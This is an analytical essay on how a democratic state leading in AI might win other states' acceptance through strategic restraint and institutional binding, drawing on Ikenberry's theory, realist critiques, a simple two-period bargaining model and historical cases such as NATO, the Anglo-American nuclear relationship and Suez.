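# Strategic restraint and institutional binding by a democratic AI leader

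## What an AI preponderance is and who would have to accept it

After 1945 the United States was much stronger than any other state, yet it joined alliances and organisations that gave weaker countries some say over its conduct. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry has argued that by limiting American power, these arrangements made it tolerable. Artificial intelligence has revived the question of how a dominant state can make its power tolerable to others. American companies build the most capable AI systems, and a number of people in industry and government expect such systems to become the main source of national power. Other states would then have to decide whether to accept the American lead, resist it or steal the technology behind it. Their decision would depend partly on what the United States could promise and whether they believed it.

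An AI preponderance is a lead in AI so large that no other state, and no coalition likely to form, can match the power it gives the leader. A decisive strategic advantage is a stronger position. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use the term for the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Unlike a state with a decisive strategic advantage, a preponderant state may still have to bargain, as the United States had to with the Soviet Union in the late 1940s.

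### From a lead in AI to a lead in power

The argument concerns systems that do not exist yet. Patell and Guest call them "powerful AI", meaning systems that outperform humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, describes what this could look like in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He imagines a datacenter as a country of 100 million geniuses, with ten million working on military strategy, ten million on drone manufacture, ten million on weapons research, and others on areas including intelligence and general science.

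AI matters in this picture because it supplies labour. A state that can multiply skilled workers by running more copies of a program gets more of whatever skilled workers produce. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) conclude in *Superintelligence Strategy* that population and inherited wealth would count for less, and that a country's economic strength would depend on how good its AI systems are and how many advanced chips it has to run them.

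The same paper distinguishes two levels of military advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while leaving their nuclear deterrent intact, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly disables a country's critical infrastructure, or with a new generation of drones. A "strategic monopoly" would remove the deterrent as well. It might come from sensors that reveal the position of nuclear submarines, methods of finding mobile missile launchers, or a missile defence that stops any surviving missiles fired in retaliation. Subnuclear dominance roughly fits an AI preponderance, while a strategic monopoly is closer to a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest list similar possibilities and stress that all of them are speculative.

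Some authors expect a lead of a few months to compound, because AI systems increasingly do the work of building better AI systems. The same lead would matter little if both sides kept improving at a steady, moderate speed. Suppose, for illustration, that capability doubles every twelve months and the rival trails by seven. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2^(7/12), or about 1.5. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same seven-month lag would be a factor of 2^7, or 128, and the two sides would no longer have comparable tools. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its own successors.

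The leader's advantage may not compound so easily. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, each further step in capability multiplies the computing power required, so a very large advantage in chips yields a fairly modest advantage in time. Followers also spend less than leaders because they adopt proven methods and buy the same training material months later at a fraction of the price. Whether a preponderance ever arrives depends on whether the leader automates research faster than the results leak to its followers, which nobody knows yet.

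### The argument for a democratic lead

The argument that democracies should seek such a lead took its present form in 2024. That October, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI by controlling the supply chain, scaling up quickly and denying authoritarian states chips and chipmaking equipment. As *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* recounts, the coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority (the stick)" and would offer the benefits of AI as a reason for autocracies to stop competing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related case in *Situational Awareness* the same year. Patell and Guest count him among those who think that sole possession of powerful AI might undermine nuclear deterrence and give its holder a decisive strategic advantage.

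In 2026 Amodei still wants democracies to lead in AI, but he has changed his position on speed. In his June essay he calls AI "likely to be the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation" and suggests that a country three years behind could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. He also argues that powerful AI may make autocratic repression deeper and possibly permanent, so it matters more than before that the strongest countries are democracies. He wants the coalition's members to share chips, organize a joint defense and admit other countries that accept the coalition's standards, while each keeps full authority over its own affairs.

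By September he was also asking developers to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could catch up. But NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes his call for democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible", and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists ways to do so, including chip restrictions and stronger protection against model theft. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, repeats that authoritarian states must not build AI first, while urging the United States to coordinate with China on safety and maintain export controls. His strategy has dropped the fast scaling of 2024 and now relies more on keeping chips and models from rivals. Amodei has an interest in these measures, since they would protect his company as well as his country.

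He does accept limits on the leader. In a January 2026 essay, summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he wrote that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. In a June essay, he added that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. A democracy would place these checks on itself at home. The June essay offers states outside the coalition an invitation to join on the coalition's terms and a clear view of the disadvantages of staying out.

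The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, and says that its public advocates call it an "entente" while others privately call it "hegemony". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts more than he demonstrates. He asks how a marginal advantage in models turns into military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics also decide wars, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. The second question is harder for the strategy because a larger lead makes it more pressing.

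### Whether a decisive advantage is attainable

The most specific doubt concerns nuclear weapons. The leader could get its way against a nuclear-armed rival on every question only if it could disregard the rival's threat to retaliate. Patell and Guest, citing Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) and a RAND study by Mitre and colleagues (2025), write that the expected harm from retaliation would have to fall below an unacceptably disastrous level, which would require many demanding technical conditions to hold.

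They are more demanding than they may seem. If a rival had 600 warheads and the leader used AI to destroy or intercept 99% of them, six would still arrive. Submarine tracking, the targeting of mobile launchers and missile defence would all have to work nearly perfectly on the same day, against an opponent who had seen the danger coming and adapted, and the leader could never rehearse the whole operation. Patell and Guest also cite a forthcoming study in which Coates concludes that sole possession of powerful AI would probably not yield a decisive strategic advantage.

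The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It argues that AI improves continuously, so there is no single threshold at which one side wins, and military advantage may go to whoever fields working systems fastest. That seems right about AI so far, but it is weaker against the compounding argument, which requires only a rate of improvement that keeps rising, not a threshold.

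The nuclear argument is strong, and it makes a permanent American monopoly of power look unlikely. But it does not rule out an AI preponderance, because dominance below the nuclear level would leave the rival's warheads intact. It also does not determine what foreign governments will believe. Patell and Guest point out that officials responsible for national security may grow more worried as AI progresses, even if the technical possibility remains deeply uncertain.

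### How large the lead is, and who holds it

A lead in AI is easier to copy than a lead in shipbuilding or steel. Training a model takes enormous computing power, but the result is a set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable chips without repeating the training. Copying them without the owner's permission is called weight theft. Distillation is a slower and less complete way to reproduce a model's abilities. A developer asks a competitor's model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers.

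Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, judging by public releases. ChinaTalk takes this figure from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and adds roughly two months because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months across dozens of tests, and quotes David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, as saying "six to nine months". The Cipher Brief's piece puts the gap at two to three months but names no source. Seven to nine months is the best available estimate, but it is uncertain because the estimates that agree may well rely on the same few data sets.

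Open-weight models trail the American frontier by roughly the same margin, because most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best systems for anyone to download. A government with enough chips can therefore run a model perhaps six to nine months behind that frontier without permission from Washington or Beijing.

The American lead in computing power is far larger. The top American developers have about sixteen times as much as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about thirteen months and that distillation erases about half of that lead, ChinaTalk reports. The gap in chip production may widen. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that, according to an analysis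 Anthropic cites, Huawei's total computing capacity will be 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

A lead of seven to nine months is between a fifth and a quarter of Amodei's three-year yardstick. The United States therefore leads in AI today but does not have an AI preponderance. Anyone who expects it to gain one is relying on the compounding, on the chips, or on closing the channels through which followers catch up.

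Companies, rather than the American government, hold these models, and they make decisions that closely resemble foreign policy. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that the company had barred access from China and by companies anywhere with majority owners based there. The government can buy what the companies make, and it has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military contracts with a ceiling of $200 million. Foreign observers may not distinguish much between the companies and the government. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military analysts treated the success of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. If the government promised restraint, the promise would therefore have to cover systems that the government does not own but that foreign observers may assume it controls.

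### Partners and rivals

That promise would have two audiences, partners and rivals. Partners are states allied with the leader or dependent on it, such as Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands. Rivals are states that compete with it for security, most importantly China.

Partners have reason to fear domination. Kumari (2026) writes in *AI slow down* that if the United States and China set the pace between them, countries outside the contest could lose influence over the rules. A country whose hospitals, banks and army ran on American models would also depend on the goodwill of a foreign government and two or three foreign firms. But partners have some leverage. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* notes that firms in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan have expertise in making advanced chips that the United States cannot easily bring home. Partners' acceptance has to be active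 because the American lead depends on their continued supplies.

Allies may also fear being abandoned if a leader that can replace soldiers with machines decides it no longer needs them. Strategic restraint is a powerful state's deliberate limiting of how it uses its power so that others accept its position. In American foreign policy debates, "restraint" is also the name of a different idea, a grand strategy of doing less abroad, and CSIS uses the word in that sense.

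A rival fears for its survival. Patell and Guest call the worst case "trampling", in which the United States exploits a decisive strategic advantage to undermine another country's existence. A government that thought this likely might consider sabotage or even war to prevent it. Nobody expects China to welcome American preponderance or help build it. For a rival, acceptance would mean only judging that waiting was less dangerous than acting, and a modest change in its estimate of American intentions might be enough to bring it to that judgment. American rhetoric has not helped. Trump responded to the proposal for a slower pace by saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

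Shared chips, joint defence and common export controls would give a partner good reasons to stay in Amodei's coalition, but a rival would cite the same measures as proof of hostile intent. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which saw Amodei's September essay as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" and to shut China out of the global governance of AI.

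## How a leading state reassures weaker ones by binding itself

The best-known account of how a dominant state can win acceptance is Ikenberry's (2000) *After Victory*, a study of what the winners of great wars did with their new power, above all in 1815, 1919 and 1945. Each time, the war had destroyed the old order and left one state well ahead of the rest. Ikenberry wanted to explain why the leading states relied more and more on international institutions, and why the order that the United States built after 1945 lasted so long.

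Realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power, expected the Western alliances to lose influence once the Soviet threat disappeared. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, Ikenberry (1998) argued that they had overlooked American strategic restraint and the ability of institutions to bind the states that join them.

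### The bargain

A state that wins a major war gains what Ikenberry calls a "windfall" of power. It can use that power to dominate other states and win every dispute over who gets what, or it can go home and leave them to their quarrels. It can also try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order that other states support, but this will work only if the weaker and defeated states stop fearing that it will dominate or abandon them.

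The leading state accepts limits on how it uses its power, and in exchange weaker states accept an order in which it remains the leader. The weaker states gain some protection against a partner that could otherwise do as it liked. The leader gives up some immediate gains, but it spends less on forcing others to comply and keeps some of its influence after its lead has shrunk.

Much of the argument rests on that expected decline. In *Institutionalized Disagreement*, a later exchange of letters about the book by the political scientists Jervis, Nau and Schweller, Nau quotes Ikenberry's premise that the leading state starts out "sitting on a declining power base". A state that expects to be relatively weaker in thirty years has good reason to write favourable rules now and make them hard to change. The premise suits a country whose ruined competitors will eventually rebuild, but it suits an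 AI leader less well if that leader expects its advantage to keep growing.

The weaker states' reason to agree is less obvious, because if they also expect the leader to decline, they could hold out for better terms later. Ikenberry raises this puzzle himself and answers that the wider the power gap, the more weaker states stand to lose from domination or abandonment, so an agreement that reduces those risks is worth most to them at the beginning, when the gap is widest.

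*Power and liberal order* (Ikenberry, 2005) distinguishes two bargains that the United States struck with its European and Asian partners after 1945. In the realist bargain, it gave them military protection and access to its markets and technology in return for diplomatic, economic and logistical support. This addressed their fear of the Soviet Union. In the liberal bargain, they accepted American leadership, and the United States eased their fear of its own power by agreeing to follow common rules and make joint decisions with them. An AI leader could easily offer the realist bargain without the liberal one. Most of what Amodei proposes to the members of his coalition, such as shared chips and a joint defence, belongs to the realist bargain.

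### What limits the leader

A state practises institutional binding when it restrains itself by committing to rules and organisations that are hard to leave and that give other states a say. It does this to lower the returns to power, meaning what a state can gain by using a temporary advantage over others.

Ikenberry takes this idea from domestic constitutions, which let the winner of an election govern but not jail its opponents or cancel the next election. The losers accept defeat rather than fight because they expect their losses to be limited and temporary. Roland (2003), reviewing Ikenberry's book, quotes its formula that stable orders "have low returns to power and high returns to institutions". Between states, a trade rule that stops the leader from ruining a dependent ally with a sudden tariff lowers the returns to the leader's wealth, because it limits what the leader can do to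 others with that wealth without making the leader poorer.

An international order with many such limits has what he calls constitutional characteristics. He contrasts it with a balance of power, in which states check one another by arming and forming alliances, and with a hegemonic order, in which the strongest state keeps control through threats and rewards. He presents the constitutional order as an ideal type and says no postwar settlement has fully matched it.

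The leader is attracted to the bargain by lock-in, which means fixing other states' policies in a pattern that suits the leader and that they cannot easily abandon. The United States tried to lock others into its postwar institutions while leaving itself as free as possible, though the institutions inevitably limited it too. Deudney and Ikenberry (1999), in *The nature and sources of liberal international order*, describe a more equal version called "co-binding", in which states bind one another with constraints that apply to all of them. They regard one-sided binding as typical of empires. The American arrangements fell somewhere between the two. This matters for AI because an organisation that controls only what partners do with American models would not reassure anyone about what Washington does with those models.

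Partners also need voice opportunities, which are regular channels for influencing the leader's decisions before it acts. Some are formal, such as a seat on an alliance council. Others exist because the American government divides power among many offices, so an ally that fails to persuade the White House can try Congress, a department or an American industry with similar interests. Deudney and Ikenberry call this "penetrated" hegemony. They argue that it gives allies a share in American decisions and makes American leadership more legitimate, though some realists regard such divided power as a handicap in foreign policy.

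An open government also gives its allies warning of policy changes. American officials argue about policy in public, so allies can usually see a change coming and prepare for it or lobby against it. How much this makes a democracy's promises more believable is an empirical question. The warning may be shorter in AI, since companies do not always release their best systems immediately.

Finally, leaving has to be difficult. Deudney and Ikenberry note that NATO's members, besides promising in writing to defend each other, planned their forces jointly, created international commands and built a standing process for political and military decisions. A member that left would have to replace all of this, and the amount to replace grows with each year of joint planning.

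### Contracts, ideas and sticky institutions

Ikenberry's argument requires institutions to be stronger than either of the two other common views at the time allowed. Neoliberal institutionalists such as Robert Keohane treat institutions as contracts between self-interested states that supply information, make negotiation easier and expose cheating. Ikenberry calls this theory "unsticky" because it explains institutions by the problems they solve and gives them little power to constrain states beyond that. Constructivists treat institutions as shared ideas that shape how states see themselves and therefore what they want. He calls this view "disembodied" and instead looks for the strength of institutions in the everyday dealings between governments and actual organisations.

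His own view draws on historical institutionalism, which studies how early choices narrow later ones. States build institutions, which then constrain them by giving advantages to some groups and closing off options for others. As officials, firms and armies adapt to the existing rules, those rules become more valuable to them and the alternatives become harder to adopt. Economists call this pattern increasing returns.

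If the United States and its allies created a joint body to inspect large AI datacentres, a neoliberal would value its reports because they would let each member check whether the others were keeping their word. A constructivist would watch for a change in attitudes, such as American officials coming to see uninspected training as something responsible governments do not do. Ikenberry's theory focuses on how many people had come to depend on the body. If chip suppliers, allied armies and American agencies had all arranged their work around it for ten years, leaving would disrupt them all.

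Keohane's school expects institutions to matter most when a dominant state declines, because they can preserve cooperation that its power once supported. Ikenberry argues that they also matter at the start, when strong and weak states first have to agree on terms. This makes his theory more useful for a new AI leader, but increasing returns take years to build up. When the power gap first opens and weaker states are most afraid, the institution is new and no state depends on it yet. Until the institution is established, something else has to support the leader's promise of restraint, and in Ikenberry's theory that is mainly the leader's democratic character.

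Ikenberry made large claims about mature institutions. He wrote that ties among the advanced industrial democracies had become so deep that cheating either could not happen or would not really matter. He has since conceded that his first statements about the order's continuity after 1989 were too strong. In *Reflections on After victory*, Ikenberry (2019) reconsiders the argument in light of the Iraq War, the rise of China and what he calls the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order.

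### When the bargain should be possible

According to Ikenberry, how far a leading state can go with this strategy depends on two variables, the first of which is the size of the power gap. A leader that is far ahead can more easily give up short-term gains and has more to offer in exchange for agreement. Weaker states have more to fear and are keener to obtain commitments. A wider gap should therefore produce more binding institutions, even though a stronger state might seem to need them less.

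The second variable is the type of state. Democracies can bind themselves more firmly than autocracies, so institutions between democracies should be harder to undo. When the power gap is large, democracies should produce the most constitutional order, while attempts at binding among autocracies should fail.

Ikenberry's three main cases fit this pattern fairly well. In 1815 Britain held a leading position, but most of the other parties were autocracies, and a proposed general security guarantee failed. Tsar Alexander's personal and eccentric foreign policy showed how little a single ruler's promise could bind his state. In 1919 more of the Western powers were democracies, and Ikenberry thinks an institutional settlement was within reach. He blames its failure on Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness, the poor use of American power and missed opportunities, along with conflicting interests among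 the allies. The 1945 settlement went furthest of the three, when the American lead was larger than in 1919 and the main Western parties were democracies.

Three cases are weak evidence for the theory. Both variables reached their highest values in 1945, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. The explanation of 1919 relies largely on personalities and mistakes, which the theory does not cover. Ikenberry also admits that the Cold War makes the role of institutions hard to assess, because a common enemy would have kept the allies together anyway. He therefore relies heavily on the years after 1991, when the alliances remained even though the enemy had gone. He later accepted that without the Cold War the Atlantic alliance would probably not have become so formal and intense.

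A democracy that dominated AI would seem to meet both of Ikenberry's conditions. But in his theory, a large power gap helps only because the leader still wants something that weaker states can refuse to give. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Summer Reading*, a review of his later book *Liberal Leviathan*, gives a fuller summary of the conditions: the leading state has to be highly dominant and able to commit credibly to restraint, and the others have to be willing to be locked in.

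### A two-period example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leading state weighs its gains over two periods of equal length. If it exploits its advantage fully, it gains 10 in the first period but only 2 in the second, because other states respond by arming, forming coalitions and withholding trade. If it binds itself, the others cooperate and it gains 7 in each period, for a total of 14 rather than 12.

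| What the leader does | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exploits its lead and then meets resistance | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Binds itself and keeps its word | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Binds itself, then breaks out at no cost | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Binds itself, then breaks out at a cost of 3 | 7 | 6 | 13 |

Binding beats exploitation by 14 to 12 if the leader values gains in the second period as highly as gains today. If it multiplies second-period gains by a weight *d* instead, exploitation is worth 10 + 2*d* and binding 7 + 7*d*, so binding is better only if *d* is greater than 0.6. A government that thinks no further than the next election might well choose exploitation.

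The result also depends on how much damage the weaker states can do by resisting. If they were so weak that the leader could still take 8 in the second period, it would get 18 in total by exploiting them and would get less by binding itself.

Even a patient leader facing effective resistance could not rely on a promise alone. By the second period the weaker states have lowered their guard, and the leader could gain 9 by breaking out but only 7 by keeping its word. Weaker states can foresee this, and if they expect the leader to break out, they will refuse the bargain and resist from the start. The leader will then lose its chance to gain 14.

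A penalty for leaving solves the problem if it is greater than 2, the difference between the 9 the leader gets by breaking out and the 7 it gets by staying. With a penalty of 3, breaking out brings only 6, so the leader does better by staying. The others can work this out too, which gives them a reason to join. The promise has become a credible commitment, meaning that others expect the leader to keep it when the time comes. The leader ends up better off because it has made one of its own options worse. But a penalty of 3 is enough only while the leader would otherwise gain less than 3 by breaking out, and that gain would increase if its lead grew between the two periods.

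Whether a weaker state should join depends on how likely it thinks the leader is to keep its word, and on how much it would lose if the leader broke it. Suppose a partner gains 4 if it joins and the leader keeps its word, nothing if it joins and the leader breaks it, and 2 if it stays out and resists. The partner should join if it thinks the leader is more likely than not to keep its word. A rival, however, might be destroyed if it trusted the leader wrongly. If that outcome counts as minus 20 and the other numbers stay the same, the rival should join only if it puts the chance that the leader will keep its word above 22 in 24, or about 92 per cent. An institution that easily satisfies partners may therefore not change a rival's behaviour.

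### Whether institutions can restrain the strong

Realists doubt that the strongest state would suffer much for leaving an institution. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller (2001) called the book a "hugely successful first step" but was sceptical that binding institutions effectively limit a dominant state. He posed a dilemma, which Nau quotes. An institution that serves as a tool of strong states can bind only weaker ones, while an institution independent of strong states lacks the power to bind them. An organisation could punish the United States only with power that the United States had lent it and could take back.

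Much of the harm that leaving does to the leader can occur without anyone enforcing the rules, although the dilemma assumes that somebody has to. Allies who no longer trust the leader can close their bases, buy weapons elsewhere or stop supplying parts, and they don't need to be stronger than the leader to do so. Governments whose firms supply the American chip industry have this kind of leverage. The dilemma has more force when vital interests are at stake, since a government that believes its survival is in danger will accept losing a base or a supplier.

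Robert Jervis agreed with Schweller that institutions are too weak to stop a great power once its leaders have decided to break the rules, but argued that they may have influenced its habits, domestic politics and capabilities long before then. Inside states, he gave the example of the British, German and American armed forces, which disliked chemical weapons and neglected them between the world wars. Their leaders therefore found the weapons much less attractive during the Second World War than they would have after years of investment. Between states, he credited NATO with meeting many of West Germany's needs for security and status, which is much of the reason Germany has no nuclear weapons.

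This seems to me a poor basis for defending Ikenberry's full claim, because Jervis himself thought that American power and geographical isolation let the United States resist much of this influence. On that point he found Schweller more convincing than Ikenberry. The argument about capabilities is still valuable for AI. It does not require a powerful state to obey anyone in a crisis, because a government cannot use a weapon it never developed.

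Schweller replied that Jervis's argument is very hard to disprove, because a defender can respond to any violation by saying that the state would have broken more rules without the institution. His proposed test was whether members break the rules less often over time, even as the dominant state declines, as they should if institutions change what states want. If violations become more frequent as it declines, its power was probably the main reason members had complied. The Trump administration's attacks on the postwar order seem to support Schweller, but the test requires a longer record covering many members.

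He himself attributed the calm among Western states after the Cold War to their trust in American intentions. They shared goals and values with the United States and had no reason to expect aggression, so their institutions were a consequence of peace, not its cause. Nau made the related criticism that, by Ikenberry's own account, the size of the power gap and the type of state determine whether binding institutions appear, which makes those two variables the primary causes. Nau also pointed out that an order can have many institutions without being constitutional. The Soviet Union used institutions extensively in the Warsaw Pact, its alliance with Eastern Europe, but the members did not regard Soviet rule as legitimate.

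Ikenberry's position can withstand part of this objection. Democracy and a large lead may explain which states can offer binding institutions, while the institutions still provide some of the reassurance. Similarly, a bank may lend only to people with steady incomes, but the mortgage still stops the borrower from selling the house and keeping the money. The disagreement matters for an AI treaty. If reassurance comes almost entirely from trust in American intentions, a treaty would add little for partners who already trust Washington, and it would be worth little to them after an election that destroyed their trust.

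### Whether the size of the gap explains the calm

John Mearsheimer, another prominent realist, holds that institutions reflect the distribution of power and have little independent effect on what states do. He and others expected the Western alliances to decay after the Cold War, and the alliances' survival counts against that prediction. It counts less against Robert Gilpin's version of realism, in which a dominant state creates institutions to serve its interests and those institutions weaken as its power declines. The American lead grew in the 1990s, so Gilpin's theory would also have predicted that American institutions would last.

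Deudney and Ikenberry observe that two kinds of realism contradict each other about order. In balance-of-power theory, a concentration of power provokes resistance, while in hegemonic theory it produces order. A realist who relies on hegemonic theory therefore has to explain why the weaker states do not resist.

Ikenberry treats the absence of balancing against the United States after the Cold War as a central puzzle. William Wohlforth's explanation, as Ikenberry summarizes it, doesn't depend on institutions. American power was so much greater than anyone else's that balancing would not have worked. States that see no chance of success behave much like states that feel safe, so the absence of hostile coalitions is weak evidence that American restraint reassured anyone.

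Ikenberry's best answer is that hopelessness can explain why states do not resist, but not why the Western states also kept their relations open and in some areas extended their cooperation through institutions. Even so, they may have cooperated because the United States rewarded them for it. Michael Mastanduno, whom Ikenberry also cites, argued along these lines that Washington used its material resources to co-opt and reassure its allies. The evidence from the 1990s fits a mixture of reassurance, rewards and resignation, and the theory includes no method for measuring the share of each.

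Wohlforth's argument would apply to an AI preponderance only if other states had no easy way to catch up. A country that wanted to match the American armed forces in 1999 would have needed decades to build its own, but one that wants to match an American AI model might be able to copy the weights, if it has the chips to run them. States might therefore try to steal the weights even if they saw no point in balancing against the United States.

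### States outside the order

These arguments mainly concern states inside the Western order. Glaser (2019) considers this a basic weakness of the concept of a liberal international order, which he calls inward looking because it deals with relations among members and neglects their relations with other states. Limits on how the United States treats Japan do not automatically limit how it treats China. Schweller listed American actions after the Cold War, including the enlargement of NATO and military interventions from Haiti to the Balkans, and asked whether this was the record of a bound hegemon. Ikenberry could answer that the institutions restrained American conduct towards members, but that would do little to reassure a government outside them.

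Binding can include former enemies. Deudney and Ikenberry treat NATO partly as a solution to the problem of German power, and they describe co-binding as a way to tie down states that might threaten one another. But West Germany and Japan entered the American order after total defeat and occupation, while China would have to be persuaded when it could still refuse. China might also dislike the terms and not want to be locked into them, even though lock-in appeals to the leader. The Council on Foreign Relations review objects that rising powers want to rewrite international rules to suit their own values.

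Ikenberry argues that Western institutions help explain why the Soviet Union gave up the Cold War with so little resistance and accepted a united Germany inside NATO. He says Soviet leaders saw that these institutions made Western states less likely to exploit them while they reformed. If he is right, US restraint towards its allies also reassured an adversary. But the Soviet Union still had thousands of nuclear weapons, so it would have kept a deterrent even if it had misjudged Western intentions. A rival that feared AI might neutralise its deterrent would need much stronger evidence of restraint before it took the same risk.

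## What happened when the United States offered restraint

The American record since 1945 can test these arguments only where the United States wanted something that its commitments forbade or its partners opposed. When a state keeps a promise that it wanted to keep anyway, its behavior doesn't show whether the promise limited it. The cases also need to be chosen carefully. In *Pushing Restraint*, the historian Roberts (2001) complained that Ikenberry relied on "a highly edited and selective version of historical reality", and it would be just as easy to select only the betrayals.

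### What Washington gave its partners and what it kept

In July 1944, delegates from 44 governments met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire. They agreed on a monetary system and founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency. Other members fixed the value of their currencies against the dollar. In return, the United States promised to exchange dollars held by foreign governments for gold at 35 dollars an ounce. This limited the United States, because a government that distrusted American policy could exchange its dollars for gold. But the United States kept more votes in the IMF than any other member, enough to block major decisions. It also rejected a British plan to put pressure on countries with large trade surpluses, which at the time mainly meant the United States.

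NATO followed the same pattern. Under the 1949 treaty, each member treats an attack on one as an attack on all, but responds with "such action as it deems necessary". The United States gave up the option of sitting out the start of a European war, which it had done in 1914 and 1939, and the troops it later stationed in Germany made staying out even less realistic. The United States kept control of its nuclear weapons, and an American officer has always commanded the alliance's forces in Europe. The allies decide by consensus, so each can block a NATO decision, but none can block what the United States does outside NATO.

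In his 2005 essay, Ikenberry describes the United States as "deeply ambivalent" about making permanent security commitments and letting intergovernmental bodies dictate its policies. The United States bound itself less to its Asian partners than to its European ones. It dealt with Japan, South Korea and others mostly through separate treaties, so they had no common council in which to combine against an American proposal. Ikenberry calls this a "hub and spoke" system and thinks a global version, with client states and special relationships, would be "neo-imperial". An AI leader that licensed its models to each ally on separate terms would follow the Asian pattern.

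### Britain and the bomb

Nuclear weapons were a harder test of the bargain than money or troops, because for four years only the United States had them, though it had not developed them alone. In 1941 Britain was ahead in the science, and Winston Churchill's adviser Lord Cherwell already saw the danger of leaving the work to a friendly country. However much he trusted his neighbour, he wrote, "I am very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy". Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* describes the episode.

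Wartime Britain could not spare the steel or the skilled workers for even a pilot plant, so it joined the American project as the junior partner. Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, the two countries pooled their efforts and promised not to use the bomb against an enemy without each other's consent. This gave Britain a formal veto over American use of nuclear weapons, a stronger say than any ally has had since. In 1944 Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt agreed that full collaboration would continue after the war until both countries agreed to end it. Both agreements were secret. Roosevelt told nobody in his government about the second one, and it had no effect after his death.

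Congress ended the partnership with Britain without knowing the terms it was breaking. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* banned the export of fissionable material and postponed any sharing of industrial know-how until there were "effective and enforceable safeguards" against its destructive use. Anyone who passed on restricted data could face the death penalty. The bill had originally allowed some scientific exchange with other countries. In February 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy network in Canada. Lawmakers reacted by changing the section "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information", and the resulting restrictions applied to Britain too.

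In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told them that Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly". The American law was only one cause of the decision. British officials had begun planning to produce plutonium in September 1945, almost a year before Congress passed the law, and Bevin also wanted the prestige of a British bomb. But by 1947 the law had removed the main alternative, which was to share the American programme.

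In the next bargain, Britain gave up much of what had given it influence. When members of Congress learned about the wartime agreements, they objected to the British veto and to Britain's half-share of the uranium from the Congo, which the American programme badly needed. In early 1948 Britain gave up the veto and much of the uranium in exchange for some technical information. According to Brown, it had little left to bargain with afterwards. American bombers arrived in Britain during the Berlin airlift of 1948 without any explicit agreement on their use, and the British did not know the American war plan. In 1950 Clement Attlee flew to Washington because he feared that Harry Truman might use the bomb in Korea. Truman was ready to promise that he would first obtain British consent, but his secretary of state, Dean Acheson, stopped him.

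Britain exploded its own bomb in 1952 and decided in 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb, which its leaders hoped would help them restrain one superpower while deterring the other. The United States resumed full cooperation with Britain, its closest ally, only in 1958, after the Soviet Sputnik satellites had made the American defence establishment feel vulnerable and Washington wanted help. By then Britain had built much of what it had been refused. It stayed in NATO throughout. A partner that decides to build its own version of a dominant technology no longer wants to rely on the leader's promises, but it may still remain in the leader's order.

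### Suez

In the autumn of 1956 Britain and France joined Israel in attacking Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal and bring down President Nasser. This time the allies broke the rules, and the United States forced them to stop.

Patrick Porter, in a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how the United States forced Britain to back down in the Suez crisis of 1956. The American Sixth Fleet followed British ships in the Mediterranean, interfered with their radar and sonar, and shone searchlights on them at night. The pound was falling and Britain was short of oil. Dwight Eisenhower's terms were "no ceasefire: no loans". American opposition also held up British borrowing from the IMF, and Britain gave way within days.

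Porter treats Suez as evidence that American leadership rested on coercion. It also fits Schweller's view of institutions as tools the strong use to bind the weak, since the IMF gave Washington another means of pressure. No ally could have done the same to the United States. Yet Eisenhower was enforcing a rule against aggression that protected a much weaker state outside the alliance, even though this did some harm to his own side. Governments such as Egypt's and India's had reason to find this reassuring, whatever Britain thought of it.

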